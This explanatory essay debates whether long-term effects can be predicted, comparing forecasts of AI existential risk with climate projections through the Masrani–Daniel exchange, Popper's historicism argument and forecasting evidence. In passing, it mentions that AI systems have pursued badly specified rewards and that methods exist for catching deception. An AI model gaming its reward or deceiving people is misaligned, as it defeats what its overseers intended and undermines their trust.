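# Can the long-term effects of our actions be predicted? Existential risk from AI compared with climate mitigation

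## The dispute over whether long-term effects can be predicted

Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do now depends mainly on how our actions may affect the far future. Its defenders argue that humanity may last for millions of years, that future people matter as much as people alive today, and that even a small improvement to such a long future outweighs almost anything we could do for the present. They concentrate on preventing catastrophes that would cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future, and many of them consider artificial intelligence (AI) the most likely cause of one. Critics object that nobody can foresee the effects of an action so far ahead. Defenders answer that governments already pay to cut greenhouse-gas emissions based on uncertain projections for 2100, and that few people think this is foolish.

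The two positions met in an online exchange that began in December 2020. In *against longtermism* (2020), Vaden Masrani, then a graduate student in machine learning at the University of British Columbia, argued that longtermism depends on predictions nobody can make. He posted the essay for discussion as *A case against strong longtermism* (2020) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can by evidence and calculation. Max Daniel, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied there that climate change and AI safety "differ in degree but not in kind". Masrani answered in full in July 2021. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (2021), he quoted Daniel's sentence and rejected it, arguing that climate forecasts use physical laws while AI forecasts use only trends. In *A Sequence Against Strong Longtermism*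 (2021), he thanked Daniel as one of five critics without whom he would not have written the series.

### Masrani's objections

Masrani attacked strong longtermism as presented in an earlier draft of *The case for strong longtermism*, a working paper by the Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021). They define strong longtermism as the claim that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. The far future starts "a surprisingly long time" from the decision, say 100 years. They use "longtermism" alone for the milder thesis that we should be particularly concerned with how the far future goes. In the earlier draft, they wrote that readers could often ignore, in the first instance, everything an action does in its first 100 or even 1,000 years. They had removed that sentence by the time Masrani finished his series.

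The paper's reasoning runs on two terms from decision theory. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability: someone willing to bet at even odds on rain tomorrow has a credence of about 50% in rain. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability,

$$EV(A) = \sum_i p_i \, u_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $u_i$ is its value. A raffle ticket with a 1% chance of winning £1,000 has an expected value of £10.

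The draft applied this to a donor called Shivani, who has $10,000 to give away. Suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%, and that there are $10^{15}$ future lives at stake. Then the grants would save $10^{-5} \times 10^{15} = 10^{10}$ lives in expectation, and Shivani's $10,000 would account for 100,000 of them. The same $10,000 spent on malaria nets, at $3,500 per life saved, would save about three.

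Masrani accepted the multiplication but objected to its inputs. The malaria figure comes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works from field data, whereas the AI figures are the authors' assumptions, and the formula treats the two alike. He argued that a large enough assumed future can outweigh any measured benefit, so no evidence could count against the conclusion. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a commenter with a background in pure mathematics, granted part of this but noted that GiveWell's estimates also contain subjective judgements. He also faulted the paper because readers could mistake the calculation for a full comparison of the two causes, when it compares the long-run effects of AI work with only the short-run effects of malaria nets.

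Masrani made a more ambitious objection, that expected values over the whole future are undefined. Infinitely many futures are possible, Masrani argued, because tomorrow someone might shout "1", or "2", or any other number. With infinitely many cases, you cannot get a probability by counting. If black and white balls alternate in an endless row, half of them appear to be black. If the same balls are rearranged so that two black ones come before each white one, two thirds appear to be black. If the black balls are futures in which humanity dies out, the "probability" of extinction depends on the order in which the futures are listed.

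Daniel replied that this argument would also rule out everyday predictions. He was expecting guests for a Christmas party, and there were infinitely many ways the evening could go, since his housemate might walk in and shout any number. He could still form a sensible view of how many people would come by ignoring nearly everything else about the evening. A longtermist can do the same with the year in which some AI system arrives. Physicists can likewise give the probability that a radioactive atom decays within ten minutes, even though the range of outcomes is infinite. Daniel is right about this, and Masrani confirmed in the thread that he had meant only that many probability assignments are possible and that, without data, nothing picks out one of them as correct. That leaves the complaint about inputs and the question, which Daniel called empirical, of whether good probabilities are harder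 to find for distant events, perhaps prohibitively so.

The remaining objection, which Masrani took from the philosopher Karl Popper, is that history depends on future knowledge, and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. Daniel answered with Popper's own distinction between conditional and unconditional predictions. A conditional prediction is a claim that something will happen if stated conditions hold, such as that the planet will warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. An unconditional prediction has no such conditions. Popper called unconditional predictions about history prophecies, and his main example was the Marxist doctrine that communism must come. Masrani's example of a completely nonsensical prediction, "We will have AGI in the next 50 years," is also unconditional (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people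 can do). Popper allowed conditional predictions about society, and Daniel asked why longtermists could not rely on conditional predictions alone, as climate policy does.

Masrani objects to long-term predictions about the future of the human species, but he does not hold that all forecasts are equally worthless or that nobody should ever extend a trend. Daniel never claimed that forecasts about AI are good. They therefore disagree about less than it seems from their slogans. The remaining issue is Daniel's question of whether longtermism needs a kind of prediction that is infeasible or can rely on the kind we can already make.

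### Daniel's argument that the cases differ only in degree

Spread over several comments, Daniel's case comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Both forecasts extrapolate. People say that if present trends ran on with no notable intervention, the Earth would become uninhabitable in so many years. They can equally say that if Moore's law continued (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years), a computer with the power of a human brain would cost so many dollars by such a year. It is hard to say what "the power of a human brain" amounts to, but "uninhabitable" is not a crisp term either.
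2. Both concern conditions that nobody has observed. No one had seen human-level AI when Daniel wrote, and no one had directly seen a planet six degrees warmer than before the industrial age. In each case we have seen something milder. The climate has already warmed through human action, and AI systems have already failed in ways that worry safety researchers, for instance by pursuing a badly specified reward or by misbehaving on inputs unlike their training data.
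3. Both depend on future technology and politics. A forecast of warming for a given amount of emissions is of limited use to someone who does not know the state of nuclear fusion, batteries, carbon capture or relations between the United States and China in 2050.
4. Both need a choice of prior probabilities, the credences one starts from before looking at the evidence. The probability of extreme warming depends heavily on the prior for climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide causes, and no present observation dictates that prior.

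Therefore predicting a catastrophe from AI is harder than predicting the climate, but it is the same sort of task.

Daniel conceded that we have more data on climate change, and that severe warming resembles the warming we already have more closely than a disaster caused by advanced AI resembles the faults of existing systems. He counted both as differences of degree. That seems fair for the amount of data, since researchers can collect more. It is less clear for resemblance, because if advanced AI differed from present systems in just the respects that make it dangerous, more observations of present systems might not help. Daniel's comment gives no reason to rule this out.

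The argument also has a logical gap, because two cases that share four features may still differ in a fifth that matters. Masrani thought that physical law was that feature. The premises do rule out some simple reasons for treating the two cases differently. Anyone who says that AI forecasts are worthless because no one has observed the event, or because they depend on unknown technology, has to say the same about a good part of climate policy.

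The example under the first premise is also weaker than it looks. Daniel adopted the sentence about an uninhabitable Earth from another commenter, and it doesn't reflect how climate scientists make projections. They assume a path of emissions and use a physical model to compute a range of warming from it, so the extrapolation is mostly in the assumed path.

The other commenter, "brekels", took a position between the two. Brekels argued that climate change is a problem now, with past data, and is understood clearly enough that we know where to start gathering more, even on questions as open as how people will adapt. Expected-value calculations were worth much less for AI that sets its own goals, because it did not yet exist. Brekels partly agreed with Masrani about the Christmas party, since a host knows how many people he invited and how flaky his friends are. In a thought experiment about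 betting, brekels was less convinced that a meaningful risk could be estimated at all the further off the outcome was. History runs only once, so nobody can check such a probability the way one can check a coin's odds by tossing it repeatedly. Brekels did not conclude that we should do nothing, because people build and deploy AI and can discuss rules for it today. Daniel accepted the milder conclusion that, for planning, the discussion of climate is significantly more grounded.

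The disagreement has continued since the thread. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) grants that scientists make measurements and predictions about the climate more confidently than about AI, and suggests this may explain why people perceive the two risks differently. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down opinions about AI risk into chains of argument, records two speakers who call it epistemically invalid to put any probability on an AI catastrophe. Five others hold that climate change, nuclear weapons and other known threats are more credible or nearly certain. These small numbers show only that people still raise the objection. The answer affects where money and attention go. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about how likely an AI catastrophe is make it relatively more attractive to work on poverty, global health and climate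 change.

### What an intervention requires us to predict

*La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to restrict its potential permanently and drastically. An asteroid that killed everyone would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed no one. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity would not qualify if civilisation recovered. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) lists both climate change and AI among the possible sources of such catastrophes, so the two causes overlap. But the usual case for climate mitigation, which means cutting emissions or removing greenhouse gases from the air, does not depend on a risk of extinction, because droughts and floods this century are reason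 enough.

Daniel and Masrani argued mostly about whether we can foresee the harm. Someone deciding whether to pay for an intervention needs more than that.

| Prediction needed | Climate mitigation | Reducing risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the harm is without the intervention | Probability of each level of warming and damage if emissions stay on their present course | Probability of an AI catastrophe this century |
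| How much the intervention changes that | Warming that closing a coal plant prevents | Share of catastrophes that safety research or regulation prevents |
| How long the change lasts | Time until other emissions, or cheap removal of carbon dioxide, cancel the difference | Time for which humanity, once spared, survives later dangers |

Greaves and MacAskill give a number for each row on the AI side. They report that expert judgement tends to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from artificial superintelligence at 1 to 10%, and they adopt 0.1% over the coming century as a highly conservative figure. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, though they admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such estimates. Together, these figures imply that the spending would cut the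 risk by 0.001 percentage points. They then multiply this by the expected number of future lives, using a main estimate of $10^{24}$, a low estimate of $10^{18}$ and a restricted estimate of $10^{14}$. On these figures, spending $100 is equivalent to saving a trillion, a million or 100 lives, respectively. They compare this with the 0.025 lives saved by spending $100 on malaria nets, at $4,000 a life.

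Even the most cautious of those results beats the nets by a factor of 4,000, but almost all of that margin comes from the last row of the table. The restricted estimate of $10^{14}$ lives stands for ten billion lives a century over 10,000 centuries, so it assumes a benefit that lasts a million years. If the benefit lasts only one century and the other figures stay the same, $100 saves 0.01 lives, fewer than the nets save. The two break even at about two and a half centuries. If the risk is the experts' 1 to 10% instead of 0.1%, a single century's benefit is worth between 0.1 and 1 life per $100, which beats the nets without any appeal to the distant future. This arithmetic is rough, and all of it depends on the guess that the money averts 1% of catastrophes. It also assumes that the money does not make matters worse, and even a large margin would not protect against that error.

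Greaves and MacAskill address a rival view, the washing-out hypothesis, which holds that the expected difference an action makes fades with time, perhaps so fast that its near-term effects matter most. They agree that this is true of some decisions, but argue that certain states of the world, once entered, tend to last for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest case, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. They claim that survival is also such a state, though this claim is less secure, because a species that survives one danger still faces others.

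### Two horizons in one word

"Long-term" therefore covers two different timescales. A catastrophe from AI might come within decades, and the 0.1% above refers to the next hundred years, about the same span as a climate projection for 2100. Longtermists claim that most of the value of preventing such a catastrophe lies much later. The scenarios in Greaves and MacAskill range from a million years of life on Earth to ten trillion years of civilisation across the Milky Way.

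Much of the exchange on the forum shifted between the two horizons. Masrani's claim that expected values "cannot peer 1 billion years into the future" concerns the horizon of the value, while Daniel's comparison of AI with six degrees of warming concerns the horizon of the harm. Both could be right. Giving a probability for an AI disaster by 2100 may be no stranger than giving one for extreme warming by 2100, even if it is hopeless to predict what difference avoiding the disaster would make in the year one million.

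A fair comparison has to use the same time horizon on both sides. Critics can make longtermism look absurd by comparing predictions of the climate in 2100 with predictions of the population of the galaxy. Defenders can be just as unfair by citing the respectable record of short-range forecasts as evidence that we can predict the next million years. Climate policy also has distant effects, since some of the carbon dioxide we emit will stay in the air for thousands of years, but hardly anyone's case for cutting emissions depends on what happens that late.

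### A test for kind or degree

Daniel and Masrani both used the words "kind" and "degree" without saying how to decide which applies. Two cases differ in kind if one has a basis for prediction that the other wholly lacks and that no amount of extra data or effort could supply. They differ in degree if both have the same sources of error in different amounts. Three-day and ten-day weather forecasts differ in degree because the same small errors in the starting measurements spoil both, but have longer to grow over ten days. Forecasting the tides and forecasting the numbers in a fair lottery differ in kind because the tides follow the moon and the sun, whereas even a complete record of past draws doesn't help predict the next one.

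By this standard, a proposed difference counts only if climate projections have the feature where mitigation relies on it, and AI forecasts lack it entirely and have no prospect of gaining it. Having less data fails this test, and so does AI's dependence on future inventions, unless climate policy somehow avoids such dependence. Masrani's appeal to physical law is a more serious candidate, because no amount of data turns a trend into a law. But anyone making this appeal must show that laws support forecasts of emissions and damages as well as temperatures, as far as the policy needs them.

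The two cases might differ in degree in how well we can estimate the likelihood of harm, but in kind in how well we can estimate what an intervention changes or how long the change lasts. An expected value multiplies these quantities together, so if we have no grounds for estimating one of them, we have no grounds for the result, however good the other estimates are. How much that matters depends on whether the case for the intervention relies on the missing quantity. Someone who thinks the risk from AI this century is several per cent, and that money can reduce it, has a reason to fund safety research whatever happens in the distant future. If they thought the risk was one in a million, they would need to count effects in the distant future to justify the spending.

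## Does the growth of knowledge make the future of society unpredictable?

Masrani took his objection about future knowledge from *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), in which Popper attacked historicism, his term for the belief that social scientists should predict the course of history and can do so by finding its underlying laws or trends. Popper had once held a version of this belief. In an interview that Masrani quotes, he recalled being drawn to Marxism by the reasoning that if socialism was bound to come, resisting it would only add to the violence and deaths on the way, so anyone who hated war had a duty to help bring it about.

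His argument against historicism, which he gave in the book's preface, comes down to two premises and a conclusion.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper inferred that there can be no science of history comparable to theoretical physics. His argument is not specific to AI or the distant future, so taken at face value, it counts equally against a forecast of how much coal the world will burn in 2060.

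### Why Popper thought future knowledge unpredictable

Popper considered the premise about scientific knowledge decisive and nearly obvious. If we knew today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. He gave a longer proof in *The Open Universe* and credited the technique to a private communication from Alan Turing in about 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* concludes that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

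Suppose a computer starts on a problem at noon and will print the answer at one o'clock. To predict at half past twelve what it will print, the computer must reach the answer by a quicker route. But then it already has the answer at half past twelve, so it is no longer predicting a future result. If there is no quicker route, it finishes the prediction only when it finishes the problem, which is too late. A faster machine could predict the printout, but it could not predict its own results before reaching them. Popper applied this reasoning to whole societies. The world's scientists and their computers together make up one large predictor, and there is no faster predictor outside it that could predict its results.

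The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre reached a similar conclusion in *After Virtue* (1981) with a story that Masrani reprints. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When the other asks what a wheel is, the first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that nobody can invent the wheel in the future because he has just done so. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because predicting it requires spelling out the concept, which is already inventing it.

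### Predicting a discovery without making it

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper makes his claim true by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know and we don't, then we don't know it. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions, just as Popper's definition doesn't show that people will discover anything new.

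The article grants that the growth of knowledge will almost certainly keep producing surprises, since it always has. For anyone making plans, that is nearly as bad as a proof that the future of society can't be predicted. But it weakens Popper's claim to have shown this "for strictly logical reasons", because the argument now depends on the record of past surprises.

A more damaging reply is that people sometimes foresee a discovery in detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of Popper's own favourite examples of a decisive scientific test involved the orbit of Uranus. The planet was not moving as Newton's laws required, so the astronomers Adams and Le Verrier independently inferred that another planet must be pulling on it and calculated where that planet had to be. Galle then found Neptune. Astronomers had therefore predicted what they would later come to know,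 including the new planet's position.

A follower of Popper could answer that Adams and Le Verrier already had the knowledge and that Galle only confirmed it. That answer would also exempt much technological forecasting from Popper's argument. Engineers already know what a fusion power station is supposed to do, and Turing was writing about machines that think at about the time of his communication to Popper. Both cases lacked a working design and any idea of when one would come or what it would cost.

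MacIntyre's story has a similar limit. The man who describes the wheel has the idea of one, but he has not carved it or tested whether the axle will hold. Mises Wire mentions, without relying on it, the example of people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build one. MacIntyre's argument is stronger where people lack the concept. An energy planner in 1930 could not have allowed for nuclear power stations, because nobody had discovered fission. Nor could anyone in 1990 have studied the faults of today's large language models.

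People can also assign a probability to a discovery that they cannot describe. Suppose a drug company knows from experience that one in ten of the compounds it tests will work, and it is about to test 20. If the results are independent, the probability that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The company is predicting how many discoveries it will make without knowing which compound will work or why, and Popper's proof doesn't require it to know.

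This only works with a record of similar attempts, which exists for better batteries. For commercial fusion power, or for AI that people cannot control, a forecaster has to decide what counts as a similar attempt, and the probability may change a great deal with that choice. This is a serious problem of evidence, and it affects parts of climate policy as well as AI.

Popper's premise also counts against confident claims that something will never happen. In 1835, according to an essay in The Philosopher, the French philosopher Auguste Comte declared that humans could never know the chemical composition of the stars. The spectroscope, which reveals the elements in a light source, arrived in 1859. Someone who says that AI will never match human judgement, or that nobody will ever remove carbon dioxide from the air cheaply, is also predicting future knowledge. If Masrani is right that predicting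 AGI within 50 years is nonsensical, then so is predicting that it won't be developed in that time.

### How much of history depends on new knowledge

The premise that knowledge shapes history is much less controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that knowledge has strongly influenced history and is extremely likely to keep doing so. The claim about the future is itself a long-range prediction about society, inferred from the past. Popper can avoid the inconsistency by claiming only that if people keep making discoveries that matter, nobody can predict the history that results. But then he can hardly object when a longtermist makes a conditional claim too.

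The premise is also only that the growth of knowledge influences history "strongly", not entirely. Popper wrote that he had refuted the possibility of predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. So we have to ask, for each forecast, how much a discovery could change it. Everyone who will be 75 in 2100 is already alive. New medicine could change how many of them reach that age, but no discovery can raise their number above the number born. Their jobs are harder to forecast, because discoveries could change those much more.

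*Popper and the Course of History* points out that Popper's argument, even if correct, shows only that we can't know all the important developments to come, so we might still know some of them. A Marxist could accept the argument and still claim to know that capitalism is doomed. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, argues that Popper refutes Marx's theory of history but not that of Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*. Inventions seem more likely to undermine a theory that ties each stage of society to its means of production than one on which civilisations grow old like organisms, whatever they discover. Spengler may still be wrong, but his critics need a different argument to show it.

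MacIntyre was sceptical about social prediction before he wrote *After Virtue*. In *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, Morrison (1972) observed that if MacIntyre was correct, nobody could scientifically explain or predict anything social, and there could never be a social science. Morrison rejected MacIntyre's position, which went further than Popper's.

The claim that humanity would stay extinct doesn't require predicting human knowledge, because nobody would be left to make discoveries. But longtermists compare extinction with the future that humanity would otherwise have had, and new knowledge would shape every century of that future. Their claims about what would happen if humanity survived are therefore much harder to defend against Popper's argument than the claim that extinction would last.

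### Whether the argument would spare climate policy

Popper exempted conditional predictions, and he also explained why astronomers can predict eclipses without stating any conditions. They start from a conditional law: if the Sun, Earth and Moon have certain positions and speeds, there will be an eclipse on a certain date. Then they check that the bodies do have those positions and speeds. This method works for long-range forecasts only in systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent" (Popper's words, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The solar system is isolated by empty space, and its motions repeat. Popper thought such systems were very rare in nature, and he was sure that modern society was not one.

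The Earth's climate is not an isolated, stationary system either, now that people are adding gases to the air. An unconditional claim that the world will be three degrees warmer in 2100 is a prophecy in Popper's sense, even if it rests on physics, because it includes a forecast of how much fuel people will burn by then, and so of any inventions that might make them stop. Climate scientists avoid this by calculating the warming that would follow from an assumed level of emissions. New knowledge can improve their calculation, but it doesn't change how the air responds to a given amount of carbon dioxide.

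The effects of a climate policy depend on future knowledge as well as on how the atmosphere responds to emissions. Suppose a coal plant emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and has 30 years left to run. Closing it now seems to prevent 150 million tonnes of emissions. But if someone soon invents a power source so cheap that the plant would close in ten years anyway, closing it now prevents only 50 million. The harm done by each tonne also depends on future knowledge, such as whether plant breeders develop crops that tolerate heat, and governments will choose later climate policies based on what they have learned by then.

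AI safety research has the same weakness. A method for catching deception in current systems may be useless if developers switch to a different design in ten years, or unnecessary if somebody finds a better method in five years.

If the strong form of Popper's argument were sound, it would apply to climate policy as well as to forecasts about AI. The physics would be unaffected, but governments could not forecast emissions, adaptation or what cutting emissions achieves. If we include Popper's own qualification, people working on either problem may use conditional predictions.

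New knowledge does affect the two cases differently. Unknown inventions will influence how much carbon dioxide people emit and how well they cope with the heat, but we can already describe the hazard, because we understand every concept in the condition "if carbon dioxide doubles". With AI, the unknown inventions include the hazard itself. We can state a condition, such as "if developers build a system that outperforms people at nearly everything and pursues goals of its own", but what such a system would do depends on how it works, which its inventors may not have thought of yet.

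MacIntyre's point therefore applies more strongly to AI than to the climate. It applies less strongly as developers get closer to building dangerous systems, because researchers can then study real designs. If those systems resemble earlier ones, more data could close the gap, so the difference between AI and the climate is one of degree.

Popper thought that governments should act even though they cannot foresee what people will learn. He recommended that they pursue one specific goal at a time, watch for unintended effects and correct them, which he called piecemeal social engineering. Much of climate policy and AI regulation can work like this. A government can raise a carbon tax a little every year, or revise its safety tests for each generation of AI systems. But the method cannot correct a mistake that ends in extinction, and it only partly helps with carbon dioxide that stays in the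 air for thousands of years.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast about people can change what they do. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the king in Greek legend whose parents fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. The Marxist prophecy that Popper once accepted had this effect, since everyone who believed that communism was inevitable had a reason to help bring it about.

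A warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts. *The Limits to Growth* concluded in 1972 that if growth continued as before, a sudden decline in population and industry would be evident by 2072, but that people could still alter the trend. If everyone had acted on the warning and the decline never came, a reader in 2072 might overlook that condition and conclude that the forecast had been wrong.

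This excuse does not apply to every failed warning. *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass famines in the 1970s. Masrani cites two of its critics, the economist Julian Simon and the statistician Hans Rosling, who said that the prediction assumed endless exponential population growth with no technological or social progress. On their account, the forecast failed because it left out what people would learn, not because people believed the book and averted the famines. Popper's argument would lead us to expect this error.

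A forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction. Let $p$ be the probability of a disaster that experts announce, and let $f(p)$ be the probability of it once people have reacted to the announcement. The announcement is correct if

$$f(p) = p$$

Suppose the risk is 12% if the experts announce no risk, and each percentage point they announce frightens people into reducing it by half a point. Then, over the range that matters, the risk after an announcement of $p$ is $f(p) = 0.12 - 0.5p$. An announcement of 12% would be wrong, because the risk would fall to 6%, but an announcement of 8% would be correct. As long as $f$ has no jumps, some announcement will be correct.

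If people react suddenly once the announced risk reaches some threshold, there may be no correct announcement. Suppose a government ignores any announced risk below 5%, which leaves the true risk at 10%, and takes drastic measures at 5% or above, which cut the true risk to 1%. Announcing 10% then makes the risk 1%, announcing 1% leaves it at 10%, and any other figure is wrong too. Even when a correct announcement exists, experts have to know how people will respond in order to find it, and that requires a social forecast.

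Publishing a climate projection can change emissions, but it cannot change how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. An alarming projection may lead governments to cut emissions, and investors who expect cheap solar power build the factories that make it cheap. People's reactions to an AI forecast can change every part of what it predicts. A forecast that powerful systems are close attracts money, which may bring them closer. A warning about the danger may attract funds for safety research, or it may persuade a rival that the technology is worth racing for.

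Conditional forecasts avoid part of this problem. Just as climate scientists assume a path of emissions, AI forecasters can estimate how likely a catastrophe is if no government passes new rules. If governments then pass rules in response, the forecast isn't wrong, but it is harder to check. Nobody will find out what would have happened without the rules, just as nobody will observe the warming from an emissions path that the world did not take.

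### The record of long-range forecasts

Logic alone does not settle how well people forecast society. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who reported on the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The philosopher Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, cites the book for the finding that even well-qualified experts often forecast very poorly, in some contexts doing little better than chance.

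Tetlock later wrote that his experts' accuracy had declined toward chance five years out. He also wrote that there is no evidence that anyone can predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from lucky hits and obvious claims such as that there will be conflicts. His example was that nobody in 1940 could have known that Dwight Eisenhower, then an unknown colonel, would win the American presidential election of 1952.

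Tetlock advises forecasters to skip such questions and work on ones where effort improves the forecast. This is good advice for people who can choose their questions, but a government deciding whether to close coal plants, or a donor considering AI safety, has less choice, because the distant outcome matters whether or not anyone can forecast it. They may also need less detail than the name of a president. In 1940, for example, a forecaster could have said with some confidence that the winner of the 1952 presidential election would be a Democrat or a Republican.

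Tarsney suspects that Tetlock was too pessimistic about his own data. Citing a 2019 review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, he reports that the experts' accuracy declined toward chance but stayed significantly above it. On yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally common, guessing gets 50% right. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts get 70% right one year ahead and 54% right five years ahead. Their advantage over guessing has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 4, but over 10,000 independent forecasts, 54% is eight standard errors above 50%, which is too far to be explained by luck. Such a small advantage might be worthless for most purposes but still useful when a great deal depends on the answer.

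The advantage over guessing is much harder to estimate for later years, because two simple curves fit the invented figures exactly. On one, the advantage is inversely proportional to the time ahead, and on the other it shrinks by a constant proportion every year.

| Years ahead | Percentage points above chance, inverse curve | Percentage points above chance, constant yearly shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
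| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.2 | $10^{-16}$ |

Neither curve ever reaches zero. A researcher with few forecasts would struggle to tell them apart at ten years, but at a century they differ by a factor of about $10^{15}$. Tarsney asks whether the importance of humanity's future grows faster with distance than our capacity for predictable influence shrinks. On the inverse curve it might, but on the other, importance would have to grow enormously fast. We can't tell which curve applies just from knowing that accuracy falls toward chance without ever reaching it.

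In the few studies that directly compare shorter and longer horizons, forecast accuracy drops significantly as the horizon lengthens. Tarsney cites a 1979 comparison by Makridakis and Hibon, and unpublished data from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project that Muehlhauser reports. He also cites Fye and colleagues (2013), who found statistical evidence that long-term forecasts succeed less often than random guesses.

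A forecaster who knew nothing should score about as well as chance, so a result below chance suggests a consistent bias, such as expecting things to happen too soon. If the bias were stable, a reader could correct for it and still learn something from the forecasts. The result also depends on what the researchers count as a random guess, which is unclear when the forecast is that some invention will appear by a certain year.

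Muehlhauser's review covers forecasts that look at least ten years ahead, and he argues that we can conclude little from them about how well people predict even over that range. Many are too imprecise to score. Many give no probability, so it is unclear how much a miss should count against them. It is also difficult to tell how hard the questions were. Someone who predicts that France will still exist in ten years deserves less credit than someone who correctly names its next prime minister, so we learn little from a success rate that combines the two. These faults weaken the case for pessimism about long-range forecasting as well as the case for optimism, because low scores on badly framed questions are weak evidence of what careful forecasters could do.

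There is a theoretical reason to expect accuracy to fall. In some complex systems, a tiny error in measuring the present grows until it ruins the forecast. If the error doubles every $\tau$ years, starts at $\delta_0$ and becomes intolerable at $\Delta$, the forecast is useful for

$$T = \tau \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

years. With a doubling time of five years and an intolerable error about 1,000 times the initial one, that makes 50 years. Measuring the present 1,000 times more precisely adds only another 50. Tetlock blames dynamics of this sort for the limits he found, while Tarsney says only that they would be a grave problem if human societies have them in the respects that matter. Weather has them, and yet anyone can predict that London will be warmer next July than next January, because the average depends on sunlight more than on the details of today's air. Whether anything holds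 the averages of a society in place like this is an open question for emissions and AI alike.

There are few historical forecasts on the scale of a century, and the known ones are not encouraging. Skidelsky (2024), in *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair*, recalls that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that by about now most people would need to work only three hours a day, because machines would do most of the work. Machines have improved enormously, but people with full-time jobs still work far longer than that. Keynes's error therefore went beyond failing to foresee inventions. Even someone who correctly forecasts a technology, whether solar panels or AI, still has to predict what people will do with it.

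Tarsney likewise finds it hard to name anyone who successfully predicted the far future, even on the scale of centuries. The founders of family fortunes are arguably an exception, since they may have predicted the effects on their distant heirs better than chance. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore assumed that no rational person would be guided by a forecast reaching more than a few centuries ahead.

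Tarsney knew of no dataset that could be used to measure the accuracy of forecasts more than a century ahead, and the main estimates of Greaves and MacAskill place nearly all the value beyond that point. The year 2100 is closer, but it is still more than 70 years away, far beyond the five and ten years that Tetlock wrote about. Forecasts of emissions and of AI in 2100 are both social forecasts, and the measured record doesn't support either at that distance.

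## Physical laws and extrapolated trends

Popper's argument about future knowledge applies to both climate policy and AI safety, because both depend on what people will discover. Masrani distinguished them on other grounds, arguing that climate projections rest on laws, which hold everywhere and always, whereas AI forecasts rest only on trends, which eventually stop.

Masrani's model of a good long-range prediction is the return of Halley's Comet in the middle of 2061. Astronomers need only the law of gravitation and some modest assumptions, such as that no asteroid hits the comet on its way. He thought that climate projections succeed for the same reason, since they use the greenhouse effect and the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, a law of thermodynamics that determines how much water vapour air can hold at a given temperature. No comparable law guarantees that the number of transistors on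 a chip will keep doubling. Past growth does not guarantee it either, just as a child who grows one foot in the first year of life and two feet in the second will not be fifty feet tall at fifty.

Daniel had mentioned *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth* as examples of what goes wrong when planners consider only the parts of the future that look predictable. Masrani drew a different lesson, that their authors had mistaken trends for laws. This criticism is fair to *The Population Bomb* but less fair to *The Limits to Growth*, because its forecast was conditional and the date it gave is still 46 years away.

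Masrani accused Greaves and MacAskill of the same mistake because they multiply the number of lives per century by a number of centuries. But their restricted estimate assumes a constant population, so it depends on how long humanity survives and does not extrapolate a growth trend.

In a passage that Masrani quotes, Popper objected to people who treat a trend as unconditional and cannot imagine the conditions behind it changing. This is a narrower objection than saying that trends stop. A forecaster who states the conditions and checks how often similar trends have broken does not make this mistake. The contrast between climate projections and AI forecasts therefore depends on how much of a climate projection follows from physical laws and on how reliable trends are.

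### From emissions to warming

Burning fossil fuels releases carbon dioxide. The oceans and plants absorb somewhat more than half of what people emit, and the rest stays in the air. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, the concentration rose from about 315 parts per million in 1959 to about 390 in 2011.

The added gas absorbs heat that the Earth would otherwise radiate into space. Scientists call the resulting imbalance between incoming and outgoing energy radiative forcing, and measure it in watts per square metre. For carbon dioxide, a good approximation is

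$$\Delta F = F_{2\times} \log_2 \frac{C}{C_0}$$

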